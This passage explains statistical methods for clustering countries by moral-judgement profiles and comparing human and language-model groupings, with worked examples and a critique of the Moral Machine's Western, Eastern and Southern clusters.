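Hennig gives another reason for caution about standardising. If respondents rate several items from 1 to 10, and nearly everyone answers between 4 and 7 on one of them, that item may matter less to them, and leaving it unstandardised gives it less influence. A clear separation between groups also increases a score's standard deviation, so standardising shrinks the differences that the analyst hopes to find. In the example, it shrinks the gap between B and C on sparing the young. A careful study would cluster both the raw and the standardised profiles and report which countries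 change clusters.

### Measuring the distance between two profiles

The usual measure is the straight-line or Euclidean distance. For profiles x and y with p scores, it is

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x_p − y_p)²]

Euclidean distance squares the differences between profiles, which gives large differences extra weight. It puts two countries 0.3 apart if they differ by 0.3 on one Moral Machine factor and agree on the other eight, and also if they differ by 0.1 on all nine. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences instead, which gives 0.3 for the first pair and 0.9 for the second. Both measures are defensible, because moral theory does not settle whether one serious disagreement outweighs nine mild ones.

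In the Moral Machine, countries that strongly favour saving more lives also tend to strongly favour the young, with a correlation of 0.65. Euclidean distance therefore counts the tendency behind both scores almost twice. The Mahalanobis distance reduces this double counting by accounting for the correlations, but Hennig warns that the weight of each score then depends on its statistical relation to the others rather than on its meaning.

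A distance based on correlation between profiles ignores their overall level. Suppose people in one country give divorce, abortion and tax fraud average ratings of 8, 6 and 2, and people in another give them 5, 4 and 2. The Euclidean distance is 3.6, but the profiles rise and fall in exact proportion, so their correlation is 1 and the correlation-based distance is zero. Ignoring the level is useful if the difference comes from habits of using the scale, but it discards a moral difference if people in the first country really are more permissive.

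### Merging countries one pair at a time

Hierarchical clustering, in the form most common in this research, starts with every country in its own cluster. It merges the two closest clusters, recalculates the distances and repeats until one cluster remains. The methods differ in how they measure the distance between clusters I and J that contain several countries:

- Complete linkage uses the two members that are furthest apart: D(I, J) = max d(i, j).
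- Average linkage uses the mean over all pairs with one country from each cluster: D(I, J) = Σ d(i, j) / (|I| × |J|), where |I| is the number of countries in I.
- Ward's method uses the increase in spread within clusters that the merger would cause: Δ(I, J) = |I| × |J| / (|I| + |J|) × ‖m_I − m_J‖², where m_I is the mean profile of I and ‖m_I − m_J‖ is the Euclidean distance between the two means.

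Spread here means the sum of squared distances from each country to the mean of its cluster. With the raw scores of the four countries, Ward's method first merges A with B, which increases the spread by ½ × 0.05² = 0.00125, and then C with D, which increases it by the same amount. The means of these two pairs are 0.12 apart, so the last merger adds 1 × 0.12² = 0.0144. The three increases add up to 0.0169, the total spread of the four countries around their common mean. Complete linkage would put the last merger at a distance of 0.163, and average linkage at 0.122.

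Single linkage uses the closest two members, which are 0.085 apart in this case. It tends to form chains in which each country is close to the next but the two ends are far apart. Complete linkage is the opposite extreme and keeps clusters tight even if this splits a dense region. Hennig describes most other hierarchical methods as compromises between the two.

The output is a tree diagram called a dendrogram. Each country is a leaf, and the height at which two branches join shows how far apart the clusters were when they merged. To see how closely two countries are related, a reader follows their branches to where they meet. Sitting side by side means little, because swapping the two branches at any join does not change the tree. In the order A, B, C, D, for example, B and C are neighbours, but their branches meet only at the top. Cutting the tree at a given height produces the clusters.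 A cut just below the top join yields {A, B} and {C, D}, and a cut below every join yields four single countries.

Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, found that some programs plot the heights in a Ward dendrogram as squared distances and others as their square roots. In the four-country example, the last join would be 11.5 times as high as the first on the squared scale and 3.4 times as high on the square-root scale. The same data can therefore look sharply divided in one program and only mildly divided in another. They also found that some programs require squared distances as input and can produce a different tree if given ordinary distances.

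### k-means

In k-means clustering, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, in advance. The algorithm then looks for k centres that make the sum of squared errors (SSE) as small as possible:

SSE = Σ ‖x − c(x)‖²

The sum runs over all profiles x, and c(x) is the centre closest to x. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each profile to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the profiles assigned to it, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

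K-means can stop at a solution that is not the best one. If it starts with the groups {A, B} and {C, D} on the standardised scores above, every country is already closer to its own group's centre than to the other, so the algorithm stops with an SSE of 4.4, even though {A, C} and {B, D} would give 3.6. Analysts therefore run k-means from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest SSE.

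Ward's method has the same goal but cannot undo an early merger. Hennig considers it less flexible than good k-means algorithms when an analyst needs a single set of groups rather than a tree. But the tree shows smaller groups inside larger ones, which is why Awad and colleagues preferred a hierarchical method.

K-means penalises large distances within a group, so it tends to produce compact clusters of roughly equal size. If the real pattern were one large group of similar countries and a small, distinctive group close by, k-means might split the large group in two.

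### How many clusters?

The most familiar way to choose k, the number of clusters, is the elbow rule. The analyst plots the sum of squared errors for each k and looks for a bend, after which adding clusters reduces the error only slightly. Jin and colleagues used this rule to choose four clusters when they applied k-means to a model's moral preferences in 107 languages.

In *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, Schubert (2022) points out that the elbow curve looks much the same whether or not the data contain groups, and that stretching either axis can move the apparent bend. Schubert also tried several automatic versions of the criterion on evenly spread data with no groups, and all of them found clusters.

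A smooth continuum shows why. Suppose twelve countries have scores for sparing the young of 0.40, 0.42, 0.44 and so on up to 0.62. Every country is exactly 0.02 from the next, so there are no groups. Asked for three clusters, k-means nevertheless returns 0.40–0.46, 0.48–0.54 and 0.56–0.62. The step between the first two clusters, from 0.46 to 0.48, is no larger than the steps inside them. The usual measures of quality still look respectable:

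| Number of clusters | Share of the spread left within clusters | Average silhouette | Calinski–Harabasz index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 0.57 | 31 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.50 | 38 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.45 | 45 |

The first column of results would produce a convincing elbow at three clusters, since going from one cluster to three removes 90% of the spread and adding a fourth removes only another 5%. Cutting a line of evenly spread points into k equal pieces reduces the SSE to about 1/k² of its original value, so the curve always falls steeply before it flattens. The four language clusters in Jin and colleagues' study are therefore compatible with a continuum of languages.

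The silhouette compares a country's average distance a to the other members of its cluster with its average distance b to the members of the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A value near 1 means that the country is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, a value near 0 that it lies on the border between two clusters, and a negative value that it would fit better in another cluster. Analysts average the values over all countries and choose the k with the highest average. For the four invented countries, two clusters have an average silhouette of 0.58 on the raw scores and 0.22 after standardising, so the standardised clusters are much weaker. Even 0.58 does not prove that the countries form groups, because the continuum has an average of 0.57.

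The Calinski–Harabasz index divides the spread between clusters by the spread within them, with a correction for the number of clusters and the number n of countries:

CH = [(SSE₁ − SSE_k) / (k − 1)] / [SSE_k / (n − k)]

SSE₁ is the error with a single cluster. The formula resembles the F-ratio that statisticians use to test whether group means differ. Schubert warns against using it that way, because the algorithm has already chosen the groups to make their means as different as possible. The same objection applies to any study that clusters countries by their scores and then reports that the clusters differ significantly on those scores.

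The silhouette and the Calinski–Harabasz index are defined only for two or more clusters, so neither can show that a single cluster fits best. In Schubert's trial, the silhouette was highest at four clusters for the evenly spread data and at three for data from one normal distribution. An analyst who already has reason to think the data contain groups can use these indices to help choose between three and five clusters.

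The gap statistic does allow for a single cluster. The analyst generates many data sets from a uniform distribution, clusters each one, and compares its error SSE′ with the error in the real data:

Gap_k = average of log SSE′_k − log SSE_k

The usual rule selects the smallest k whose gap is at least as large as the gap for k + 1 minus an allowance for simulation error. With the twelve evenly spaced countries, the real and simulated errors would fall at about the same rate, so there should be little reason to use more than one cluster. The statistic can be wrong, as in Schubert's trial, where it recognised a single normal distribution as one cluster but divided the evenly spread data into more than ten.

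### Stability

If a clustering reflects more than sampling error, it should change little when the data change slightly. A bootstrap test checks this by drawing a new sample of the same size from each country's respondents, with some people picked more than once and others not at all, then recomputing the profiles and clustering them again. After several hundred rounds, the analyst can count how often each pair of countries shared a cluster, or compare each round with the original clustering using a measure such as the adjusted Rand index.

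The standardised clusters of the four invented countries would probably fail this test. If each score for sparing the lawful came from 1,000 dilemmas, its standard error would be about 0.03, as large as the entire difference between the countries, so resampling would often pair A with a different country. The raw-score clusters, {A, B} and {C, D}, depend mainly on the 0.08 gap between B and C on sparing the young, which is larger than the noise.

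When studying a model, researchers can resample dilemmas or paraphrases instead. Resampling only the model's answers to one fixed wording would miss the effects of phrasing and option order, and make the clusters look more stable than they are.

Unstable clusters deserve little trust, but stability alone does not show that separate groups exist. An arbitrary division of a continuum can also be stable. With large samples from the twelve evenly spaced countries, k-means would return almost the same three clusters in every round, because the best places to divide an evenly spaced line stay about the same.

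### Testing against data without clusters

*An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) recommends checking whether data have any cluster structure before running a clustering algorithm. One kind of check compares the real data with artificial data that resemble them but contain no groups. *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering* (2015) sets out a general procedure:

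1. Choose a model of how profiles would vary if there were no clusters, and fit it to the real profiles.
2. Generate many artificial data sets from this model.
3. Cluster each one with the same algorithm and the same k as the real data.
4. Compute an index of quality, such as the silhouette, for the real clustering and for each artificial one.

The model without groups can be used to generate 1,000 artificial data sets. If only five of them cluster as well as the real data, the real clusters are stronger than the model would normally produce, but if 400 do, then even a tidy dendrogram shows nothing unusual.

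The third step matters because some algorithms create false clusters more readily than others. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) used Ward's method in a simulation of 500 cases without clusters, because single linkage had found no false clusters to test. A study that uses Ward's method therefore has to compare its results with what the method finds in unclustered data.

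Most of the difficulty lies in the first step. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) warns that rejecting an unrealistic "straw man" model is easy and uninformative. Suppose an analyst divides countries into two clusters using two scores. If the scores are uncorrelated and normally distributed, the best division leaves about 68% of the spread within the clusters. If they have a correlation of 0.65, like the Moral Machine scores for sparing the young and sparing more lives, the points form a long oval, and the best division leaves only 47%. An analyst who compared such data with an uncorrelated model would conclude that there were clusters, even though the model lacked only the correlation.

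SigClust, a widely used test, avoids this mistake by fitting the correlations. According to *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013), the test divides the data into two clusters with k-means and computes the ratio of the spread within clusters to the total spread. It compares this ratio with the ratios for data simulated from a single normal distribution. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) adapts the approach to dendrograms.

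SigClust tests whether the data follow a single normal distribution, as *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) acknowledges, and data can fail that test without containing groups. When countries are split into two clusters on a single score, the variation within the clusters is about 36% of the total if the scores are normally distributed and about 25% if they are evenly spread. With enough countries spread evenly along a line, SigClust would therefore report significant clusters where none exist. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* compares the data with a distribution that has a single peak but need not be normal, which should reduce this risk. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* also shows that SigClust can miss a small group far from a large one, such as a handful of unusual countries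 among a hundred similar ones.

A significant result rules out the model without clusters but does not confirm the number of clusters or their membership. Data with two real groups could pass the test even if the analyst had divided them into three. *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering* therefore recommends plotting the index at every k for both the real and the artificial data, to see at which k the clusters in the real data stand out most.

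Awad and colleagues validate their clusters by comparing them with random groupings of countries, but this does not test whether the clusters are separate. If moral preferences changed gradually across the world, with no separate clusters, any reasonable algorithm would still group neighbours together and easily outperform random assignment.

### Gradients, maps and distances

When countries form a continuum, a gradient usually describes them better than groups do. Awad and colleagues report that a rise of one standard deviation in the rule of law goes with an increase of 3.4 percentage points in the preference for sparing lawful pedestrians. This relation uses every country's position. Dividing the twelve evenly spaced countries into three clusters puts those at 0.46 and 0.48 in different clusters and those at 0.40 and 0.46 in the same one. One way to test whether clusters add anything to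 the gradient is to check whether knowing a country's cluster as well as its position improves predictions of its answers to new moral questions.

A two-dimensional map is useful when countries differ in two main ways. Principal component analysis, which underlies the version of the Inglehart–Welzel map described earlier, finds the two directions in which profiles vary most. Awad and colleagues drew such a map from the nine Moral Machine scores, but most pairs of those scores are only weakly correlated, so two dimensions leave out much of the variation. Hennig notes that the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that separate groups, so a map can miss clusters that exist in the full profiles.

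If a map distorts the distances too much, the analyst can work with the distances themselves. A table of every pair among 130 countries has 8,385 entries, which is too many to read but easy to analyse. Awad and colleagues compared just the distances from the United States with an index of cultural distance based on the World Values Survey, and found a rank correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries. Researchers can use the same kind of comparison to test whether a model reproduces the distances between countries, without first choosing a number of clusters.

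Discrete groups are the better description when countries' profiles bunch together with few in between, or when someone has to make a limited number of decisions, such as how many versions of a product to offer.

### Clustering people instead of countries

All the methods above start from national averages, which can hide differences between people within a country. Suppose some people in the four invented countries always spare the young and the rest choose at random. The first type has an AMCE of 1 and the second has 0, so a country's score equals its share of the first type. That share is 60% in A and 44% in D. Clustering the averages suggests that A and D have different moral cultures, although both contain the same two types in somewhat different proportions.

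Latent class analysis looks for such types directly. It assumes that each person belongs to one of several unobserved classes, and that each class has its own probability of giving each answer. The probability of a person's full set of answers y₁, …, y_J is then

P(y₁, …, y_J) = Σ_c π_c × P(y₁ | c) × … × P(y_J | c)

where π_c is the share of people in class c. The program estimates the shares and the answer probabilities together, and the analyst can then compare how common each class is in different countries. This is the better tool when disagreement within countries is large, or when people seem to follow distinct rules. Awad and colleagues note that Moral Machine users could weigh up all nine factors or adopt a simple rule such as letting the car always carry on.

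The method needs several answers from each person. The two age dilemmas in a Moral Machine session are too few to infer much about one visitor's view of age, whereas a survey respondent who rates 19 acts provides much more information. The multiplication in the formula also assumes that, within a class, knowing a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another. Two nearly identical questions about divorce would violate this assumption, and the program might add a class to account for the correlation between them.

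Latent class analysis can also find classes in a continuum. Analysts often choose the number of classes with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Hennig notes that in a large enough sample, this criterion will separate two overlapping distributions even if together they form a single peak. With thousands of respondents, it may therefore favour extra classes that differ only slightly, so the analyst has to judge whether they are distinct enough to count as different moral outlooks.

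## Measuring agreement between two groupings

To test whether a model reproduces the human grouping of countries, researchers cluster the human and model profiles separately, then score how well the two groupings agree. They can't compare cluster numbers directly, because the numbering is arbitrary and cluster 1 in one grouping may correspond to cluster 3 in the other. Most scores therefore depend on which countries share a cluster.

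### The Rand index and its adjusted version

The Rand index is the share of pairs of countries that both groupings treat alike, either by putting the two countries together or by keeping them apart:

RI = (pairs together in both + pairs apart in both) / all pairs

In the preceding section, the raw scores of four invented countries gave the clusters {A, B} and {C, D}, and the standardised scores gave {A, C} and {B, D}. Four countries form six pairs. A–B and C–D are together only in the raw grouping, A–C and B–D are together only in the standardised grouping, and A–D and B–C are apart in both. The groupings agree on two of the six pairs, so the Rand index is 2/6, or 0.33.

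That may look like partial agreement, but random groupings would do better on average. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this:

ARI = (RI − E) / (1 − E)

Here E is the average Rand index that would result from shuffling the countries at random while keeping the cluster sizes fixed. If p is the share of pairs that are together in one grouping and q the share in the other, then

E = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

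In the example, two of the six pairs are together in each grouping, so p and q are both 1/3 and E is 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9. The ARI is (1/3 − 5/9) / (1 − 5/9) = −0.5. A score of 1 means the groupings are identical, 0 is the average for random groupings, and a negative score means less agreement than that average. Chacón and Rastrojo (2020), in *Minimum adjusted Rand index for two clusterings of a given size*, prove that −0.5 is the lowest possible value. With five clusters in each grouping, the minimum is about −0.38.

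The correction matters most when there are many clusters, because most pairs are then apart in both groupings even if the groupings are unrelated. Two unrelated groupings of twelve countries have an average Rand index of 0.60 if each has three clusters of four, and 0.83 if each has six clusters of two. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, compared thousands of random groupings with a fixed "true" one. The average Rand index rose with the number of clusters in the random grouping, while the average ARI stayed close to zero. Without the correction, a random grouping into seven clusters would tend to score higher than a random grouping into three.

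Random groupings have an average ARI of zero, but a single one can still score high by luck. Four countries can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so a random division into pairs matches the human one perfectly, with an ARI of 1, a third of the time. For twelve countries in three clusters of four, the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 5,775. A study with only a few languages should therefore report how often shuffling produces an ARI at least as high as the one it found.

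The ARI also depends on which random groupings are used as the baseline. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, point out that k-means fixes the number of clusters but not their sizes, whereas the usual ARI assumes both are fixed. When one grouping is a reference, such as the human one, they suggest keeping it fixed and comparing it with random groupings whose cluster sizes vary. Four countries can form two clusters in seven ways, including four that leave one country on its own. Averaging over all seven gives an E of 0.52 and changes the example's ARI to −0.4.

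Even when studies define chance in the same way, their scores are hard to compare. *A close-up comparison of the misclassification error distance and the adjusted Rand index* (2019) notes that an ARI of 0.82 for one pair of groupings need not mean closer agreement than 0.73 for another, because the agreement expected by chance (E) may differ between the pairs.

### Adjusted mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing a country's cluster in one grouping reduces uncertainty about its cluster in the other. If n countries are grouped in two ways, U and V, it is

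I(U, V) = Σ (n_ij / n) × log[n × n_ij / (a_i × b_j)]

where a_i is the size of cluster i in U, b_j is the size of cluster j in V, and n_ij is the number of countries in both. In the four-country example, each raw cluster contributes one country to each standardised cluster. Knowing that a country is in {A, B} therefore does not help to predict whether it is in {A, C} or {B, D}, and the mutual information is zero.

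Like the Rand index, mutual information tends to rise with the number of clusters, so Vinh and colleagues adjusted it in the same way:

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (H − E[I])

E[I] is the average mutual information after random shuffling. H is usually the mean entropy of the two groupings, where entropy is the uncertainty about which cluster a randomly chosen country belongs to. The four-country example again scores −0.5. According to *FastAMI* (2023), adjusted mutual information is still biased towards groupings with more clusters when a study compares several groupings with one fixed reference.

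### Purity and maximum matching

To calculate purity, the analyst labels each model cluster with the most common human cluster among its countries, then finds the share of all countries whose human cluster matches their label. In the four-country example, each model cluster is split evenly between two human clusters, so purity is 0.5.

Maximum matching adds the condition that each human cluster can be paired with only one model cluster. The analyst chooses the pairing that covers the most countries and reports the share covered. That share is also 0.5 in the example, so two of the four countries would have to change cluster to make the groupings identical.

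The two scores diverge when the model has more clusters than the human data. Suppose people's answers put twelve countries into three clusters of four. The model also starts with three clusters, each containing two countries from one human cluster and one from each of the others, with a different human cluster supplying the pair each time. The analyst then asks for six clusters, which splits each model cluster into the matching pair and the two remaining countries, and finally for twelve clusters of one country each.

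| Model clusters | Purity | Maximum matching | Rand index | ARI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Splitting a cluster never lowers purity, and purity reaches its maximum when the model puts each country in its own cluster, since a cluster of one is always pure. Purity can also be high when one human cluster is very large. If ten of the twelve countries belonged to one human cluster, a model that put all twelve together would score 0.83. Purity can be adjusted for chance too, because the formula that turns the Rand index into the ARI works for any index with a known maximum and average, as *Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022) explains.

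Another way to stop the number of clusters from affecting the agreement score is to use the same number in both groupings. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* chooses the number that gives the survey data the highest silhouette score, then uses that number to cluster the model's scores. This makes the comparison fairer, but it forces the model's scores into that many clusters even if they form a continuum.

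### Correlating distances

To compare distances instead of clusters, researchers compute the distance between each pair of countries in the human profiles, do the same for the model's profiles, and correlate the two lists. A high correlation means that countries whose people judge alike also have similar profiles in the model.

For the four invented countries, the correlation between raw and standardised distances is 0.54, but the ARI between the resulting clusters is −0.5. Both sets of distances put A and D furthest apart, and clustering discards this information.

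The usual significance test for a correlation does not apply, because the pairs are not independent: each country appears in several of them, so one unusual country affects many distances at once. The Mantel test deals with this by shuffling the country names in one table of distances, moving each country's row and column together. The analyst recomputes the correlation after each shuffle, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a correlation at least as high as the real one. For the four countries, 4 of the 24 possible orders produce a correlation that high, so the p-value is 0.17.

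The choice of test can change a study's conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* compared how much models' moral ratings differ between nine languages with how much the quality of institutions differs between the places where those languages are spoken. In its first experiment, the correlation across the 36 pairs of languages was 0.376. A test that treats the pairs as independent would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.01, but the Mantel test gave 0.101.

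Neighbouring countries often resemble each other, and the shuffling in the Mantel test destroys this pattern. According to a criticism reported in *Inferential Structure Determination of Chromosomes from Single-Cell Hi-C Data*, the shuffled data are then too disorderly to be a fair baseline, which makes the p-value too small. *Future Tense and Economic Decisions*, which uses the test to compare cultures, describes simulations with conflicting results. Some found no excess of false positives, but another found one when cultures borrow from each other, as neighbours tend to. To reduce the problem, *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) repeats its comparison of models with the World Values Survey after removing the part of each distance that geography predicts.

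A correlation between distances also ignores their overall size. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), a comparison of Wikipedia's language editions, found that the editions differed more on religion than on other subjects, although the pattern of distances between languages was partly the same across subjects. Similarly, a model's distances between countries could all be a tenth of the human distances and still have a correlation of 1 with them.

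### Comparing dendrograms

The cophenetic correlation compares two dendrograms without cutting them into clusters. In each dendrogram, the cophenetic distance between two countries is the height at which their branches first join. The cophenetic correlation is the correlation between these distances in the two dendrograms, taken over all pairs of countries.

In the raw tree of the four countries, A–B and C–D join low down and the other four pairs join only at the top. In the standardised tree, A–C and B–D join low down. The cophenetic correlation between the two trees is −0.5, the same as the ARI, because each tree has only one level of grouping below the top. In a larger tree, the correlation also reflects whether small groups combine into the same larger ones.

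Cophenetic correlation can also refer to a check on a single tree, which correlates the tree's cophenetic distances with the original distances between profiles. The correlation is 0.83 for the raw tree and 0.57 for the standardised one, so the standardised tree preserves its original distances less faithfully. If either tree badly distorts these distances, comparing the two trees provides little information about the profiles.

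### Matching profiles and matching clusters

The most direct comparison measures the distance between each country's human profile and the model's profile for that country. The distance may be a mean absolute difference, a Euclidean distance or, as in Libovický's study, a mean squared difference. These measures treat each country separately, so they do not test whether the model reproduces the relations between countries. Averages also hide disagreement within a country, so Libovický adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the full distributions of answers.

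A model can have nearly correct profiles and the wrong clusters, or the right clusters and completely wrong profiles. Suppose four other countries have these scores for sparing the young:

| Country | People | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.46 | 0.48 | −0.46 |
| X | 0.48 | 0.51 | −0.48 |
| Y | 0.52 | 0.49 | −0.52 |
| Z | 0.54 | 0.52 | −0.54 |

The human scores divide into two clusters, {W, X} and {Y, Z}. Model 1's scores are all within 0.03 of the human scores, but their clusters are {W, Y} and {X, Z}. Model 2's scores give the same clusters as the human scores, but they favor sparing the old in every country. In country W, people save the young in 73% of dilemmas, while Model 2 saves the old in 73%.

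| Measure | Question it answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand index | What share of pairs do both groupings treat alike? | 0.33 | 1 |
| ARI | Do they agree on pairs more often than chance would produce? | −0.5 | 1 |
| AMI | Does a country's cluster in one grouping help to predict its cluster in the other, beyond chance? | −0.5 | 1 |
| Purity | Do the countries in each model cluster come from the same human cluster? | 0.5 | 1 |
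| Maximum matching | What share of countries can stay where they are if the groupings are to become identical? | 0.5 | 1 |
| Distance correlation | Are the same countries close together and far apart? | −0.09 | 1 |
| Cophenetic correlation | Do the same countries join early and late in the two trees? | −0.5 | 1 |
| Mean absolute difference | How far are the model's scores from the human ones? | 0.025 | 1.00 |

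Model 1 gets the clusters wrong because its errors, though small, are about as large as the differences between countries. If each score is off by up to 0.03, the gap between two countries can be off by up to 0.06, which is more than the human gap of 0.04 between X and Y. The same problem could easily arise with the Moral Machine's country scores for sparing the young, which span a narrow range. A model that gave every country 0.50 would be within about 0.10 of each country's score without distinguishing any country from another.

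Model 2 rates as perfect on every measure of grouping because reversing all the scores leaves the distances between countries unchanged. Correlating the scores themselves across countries gives −1, which reveals the reversal. Only the direct distance would detect a model whose scores were all 0.3 too high.

The right measure depends on the question. If a model is used to estimate opinion in one country, its direct distance must be small, even if its clusters are correct. Testing whether a model has picked up the similarities between cultures requires the ARI or the distance correlation, because a model can come close to every country's average without picking up those similarities.

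## The Moral Machine's three clusters of countries

The best-known clusters of human moral judgements come from the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. They applied Ward's method with Euclidean distances to nine standardised average marginal component effects (AMCEs).

By December 2017, about 2.3 million people had made the 39.61 million decisions in the data, roughly 17 each. The site opened in English and added nine other languages by March 2017. Each session had thirteen dilemmas, two for each of six attributes (sex, age, fitness, social status, number of characters, and humans versus pets) and one that was entirely random. The site also varied whether the car would have to swerve, whether passengers or only pedestrians were at risk, and whether the pedestrians had a green light. About 26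 million dilemmas were possible, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

Some of the attributes are narrower or broader than their names suggest. The score for sparing people of higher status compares executives with homeless people. The score for sparing the young covers children against adults, adults against the elderly, and children against the elderly.

### Which countries belong together

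The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains East Asian countries such as Japan and China, and many mostly Muslim countries, including Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains most of Latin America, as well as France and some territories linked to it.

The supplement to the paper also cuts the tree lower down, into nine smaller clusters. One of these contains only Kenya. The others show where the three regional names fit badly:

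| Main cluster | Typical members of the smaller cluster | Less expected members |
|---|---|---|
| Western | Germany, Switzerland, Norway, Sweden | Cyprus |
| Western | Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece | Estonia |
| Western | United Kingdom, United States, Canada | Vietnam, Tunisia, Qatar |
| Western | Poland, Russia, Ukraine | Brazil |
| Eastern | Japan, China, South Korea, Indonesia | Kuwait, Saudi Arabia |
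| Eastern | India, Pakistan, Iran, Egypt | Armenia, North Macedonia |
| Southern | France, Réunion, Morocco, Algeria | Hungary, Slovakia, Mongolia |
| Southern | Argentina, Colombia, Mexico, Chile | Turkey, Azerbaijan, the Philippines |

At this level of the tree, the Latin American countries are not as "cleanly separated in their own sub-cluster" as Awad and colleagues write. Brazil, the largest country in the region, is in the Western cluster with Poland and Russia, and the Dominican Republic is grouped with France. The Latin American group also includes Turkey, Azerbaijan and the Philippines.

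French influence is also a weak explanation for the rest of the Southern cluster. France once ruled Tunisia and Vietnam, which are in the Western cluster, and Lebanon and Cambodia, which are in the Eastern cluster. It never ruled Hungary, Slovakia or Mongolia, which are in the same small cluster as France.

Language does not explain the clusters well either. Awad and colleagues point out that Spain is next to Portugal in the Western cluster and far from the Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America. Researchers who expect a model's answers in Spanish or Portuguese to look "Southern" therefore have to decide how to treat Spain, Portugal and Brazil.

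### What separates the clusters

Awad and colleagues describe the clusters using standardised scores, but the raw scores (AMCEs) show how often people chose each option. Because each dilemma sets one kind of character or action against its opposite, the share of choices favouring one side is (1 + AMCE) / 2. The ranges below are approximate.

| Preference | Raw AMCE across countries | Share choosing this side | Contrast in standardised scores |
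|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65% to 85% | Much weaker in the Southern cluster |
| More lives over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% | None highlighted |
| Young over old | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% | Weaker in the Eastern, stronger in the Southern |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.25 to 0.45 | 62% to 73% | Similar in all three |
| Higher over lower status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60% to 75% | Weaker in the Eastern, stronger in the Southern |
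| Fit over large characters | 0.05 to 0.25 | 52% to 63% | Stronger in the Southern |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50% to 65% | Stronger in the Southern |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50% to 60% | Similar in all three |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50% to 55% | Stronger in the Western |

The three clusters largely share the same preferences but differ in how strongly they hold them. In the first six rows, every country's preference runs in the same direction. In the last three, some countries are close to indifferent, and Awad and colleagues say that people in "nearly all" countries preferred to spare women.

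The same goes for differences between individuals. Awad and colleagues divided the users who completed the demographic survey by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. Both groups in each division had the same nine preferences. Men and women both favoured sparing women, for example, but women did so more strongly.

On average, respondents in all 130 countries preferred to save the larger group, so a model with that preference in every language would match the direction of each country's preference without reproducing any of the three clusters.

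### Whether the data single out three clusters

The supplement reports four numerical checks on the clustering, but none of them establishes that three is the right number of clusters.

Two of the checks are the silhouette and the Calinski–Harabasz index, which measure how compact and well separated clusters are. Awad and colleagues plot both against the number of clusters for Ward's method, complete linkage, average linkage and k-means. They use the curves to choose a method, not the number of clusters. On the Calinski–Harabasz index, Ward's method scores higher than the other two hierarchical methods when there are fewer than 20 clusters, but lower than k-means. On the silhouette, average linkage, which Awad and colleagues did not choose, scores highest when there are fewer than ten clusters, including at three. Ward's method overtakes it only with larger numbers.

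The other two checks compare the clusters with the Inglehart–Welzel map, which assigns countries to cultural groups such as Protestant, Orthodox, Confucian and Latin American. Awad and colleagues use a version with nine groups, so they cut their own tree into nine clusters to match. Purity, the share of countries that belong to the most common cultural group in their cluster, is 0.5888 (63 of 107 countries). Maximum matching pairs each cluster with a different cultural group, and the share of countries that belong to the group paired with their cluster is 0.5421 (58 countries). Both values are far higher than those from 1,000 random assignments of countries to nine clusters.

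This is good evidence that moral profiles are related to culture, but the match is far from exact. 49 of the 107 countries would have to move before each cluster corresponded to one cultural group. The comparison uses nine clusters, so it tests the smaller groups in the tree, not whether the countries form three larger ones.

Awad and colleagues offer two further signs that the clusters are sound. Countries in the same cluster tend to have more correlated profiles, and the three clusters occupy different parts of a two-dimensional map of the scores. But any clustering would probably produce both results, even if the countries were evenly spread.

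Awad and colleagues count three clusters because they see three major branches at the top of the tree. However, a tree that merges two clusters at a time always has two branches at its highest level, and a third appears only when one of those divides. Cutting the tree at three branches is a reasonable way to summarise 130 countries, and the smaller clusters inside each branch are often easy to recognise. But the supplement reports no gap statistic, bootstrap or comparison with artificial data that lack clusters.

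### The repeat with pictures only

Because the site was available in ten languages, differences between translations might have created some of the clusters. This was a particular concern for the French-related countries in the Southern cluster. The site presents the dilemmas mostly as pictures, however, and users see a written description only if they click a button. Awad and colleagues therefore removed all responses in which the user had opened the description, recomputed the country scores and clustered them again.

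The main paper reports that the same clusters emerged, but the supplement mentions "some minimal changes", especially among the French-related countries. It gives no measure of agreement, such as the adjusted Rand index, so it is hard to tell how many countries changed cluster. The changes were concentrated in the group that prompted the test, which is a reason to be careful about that group's membership.

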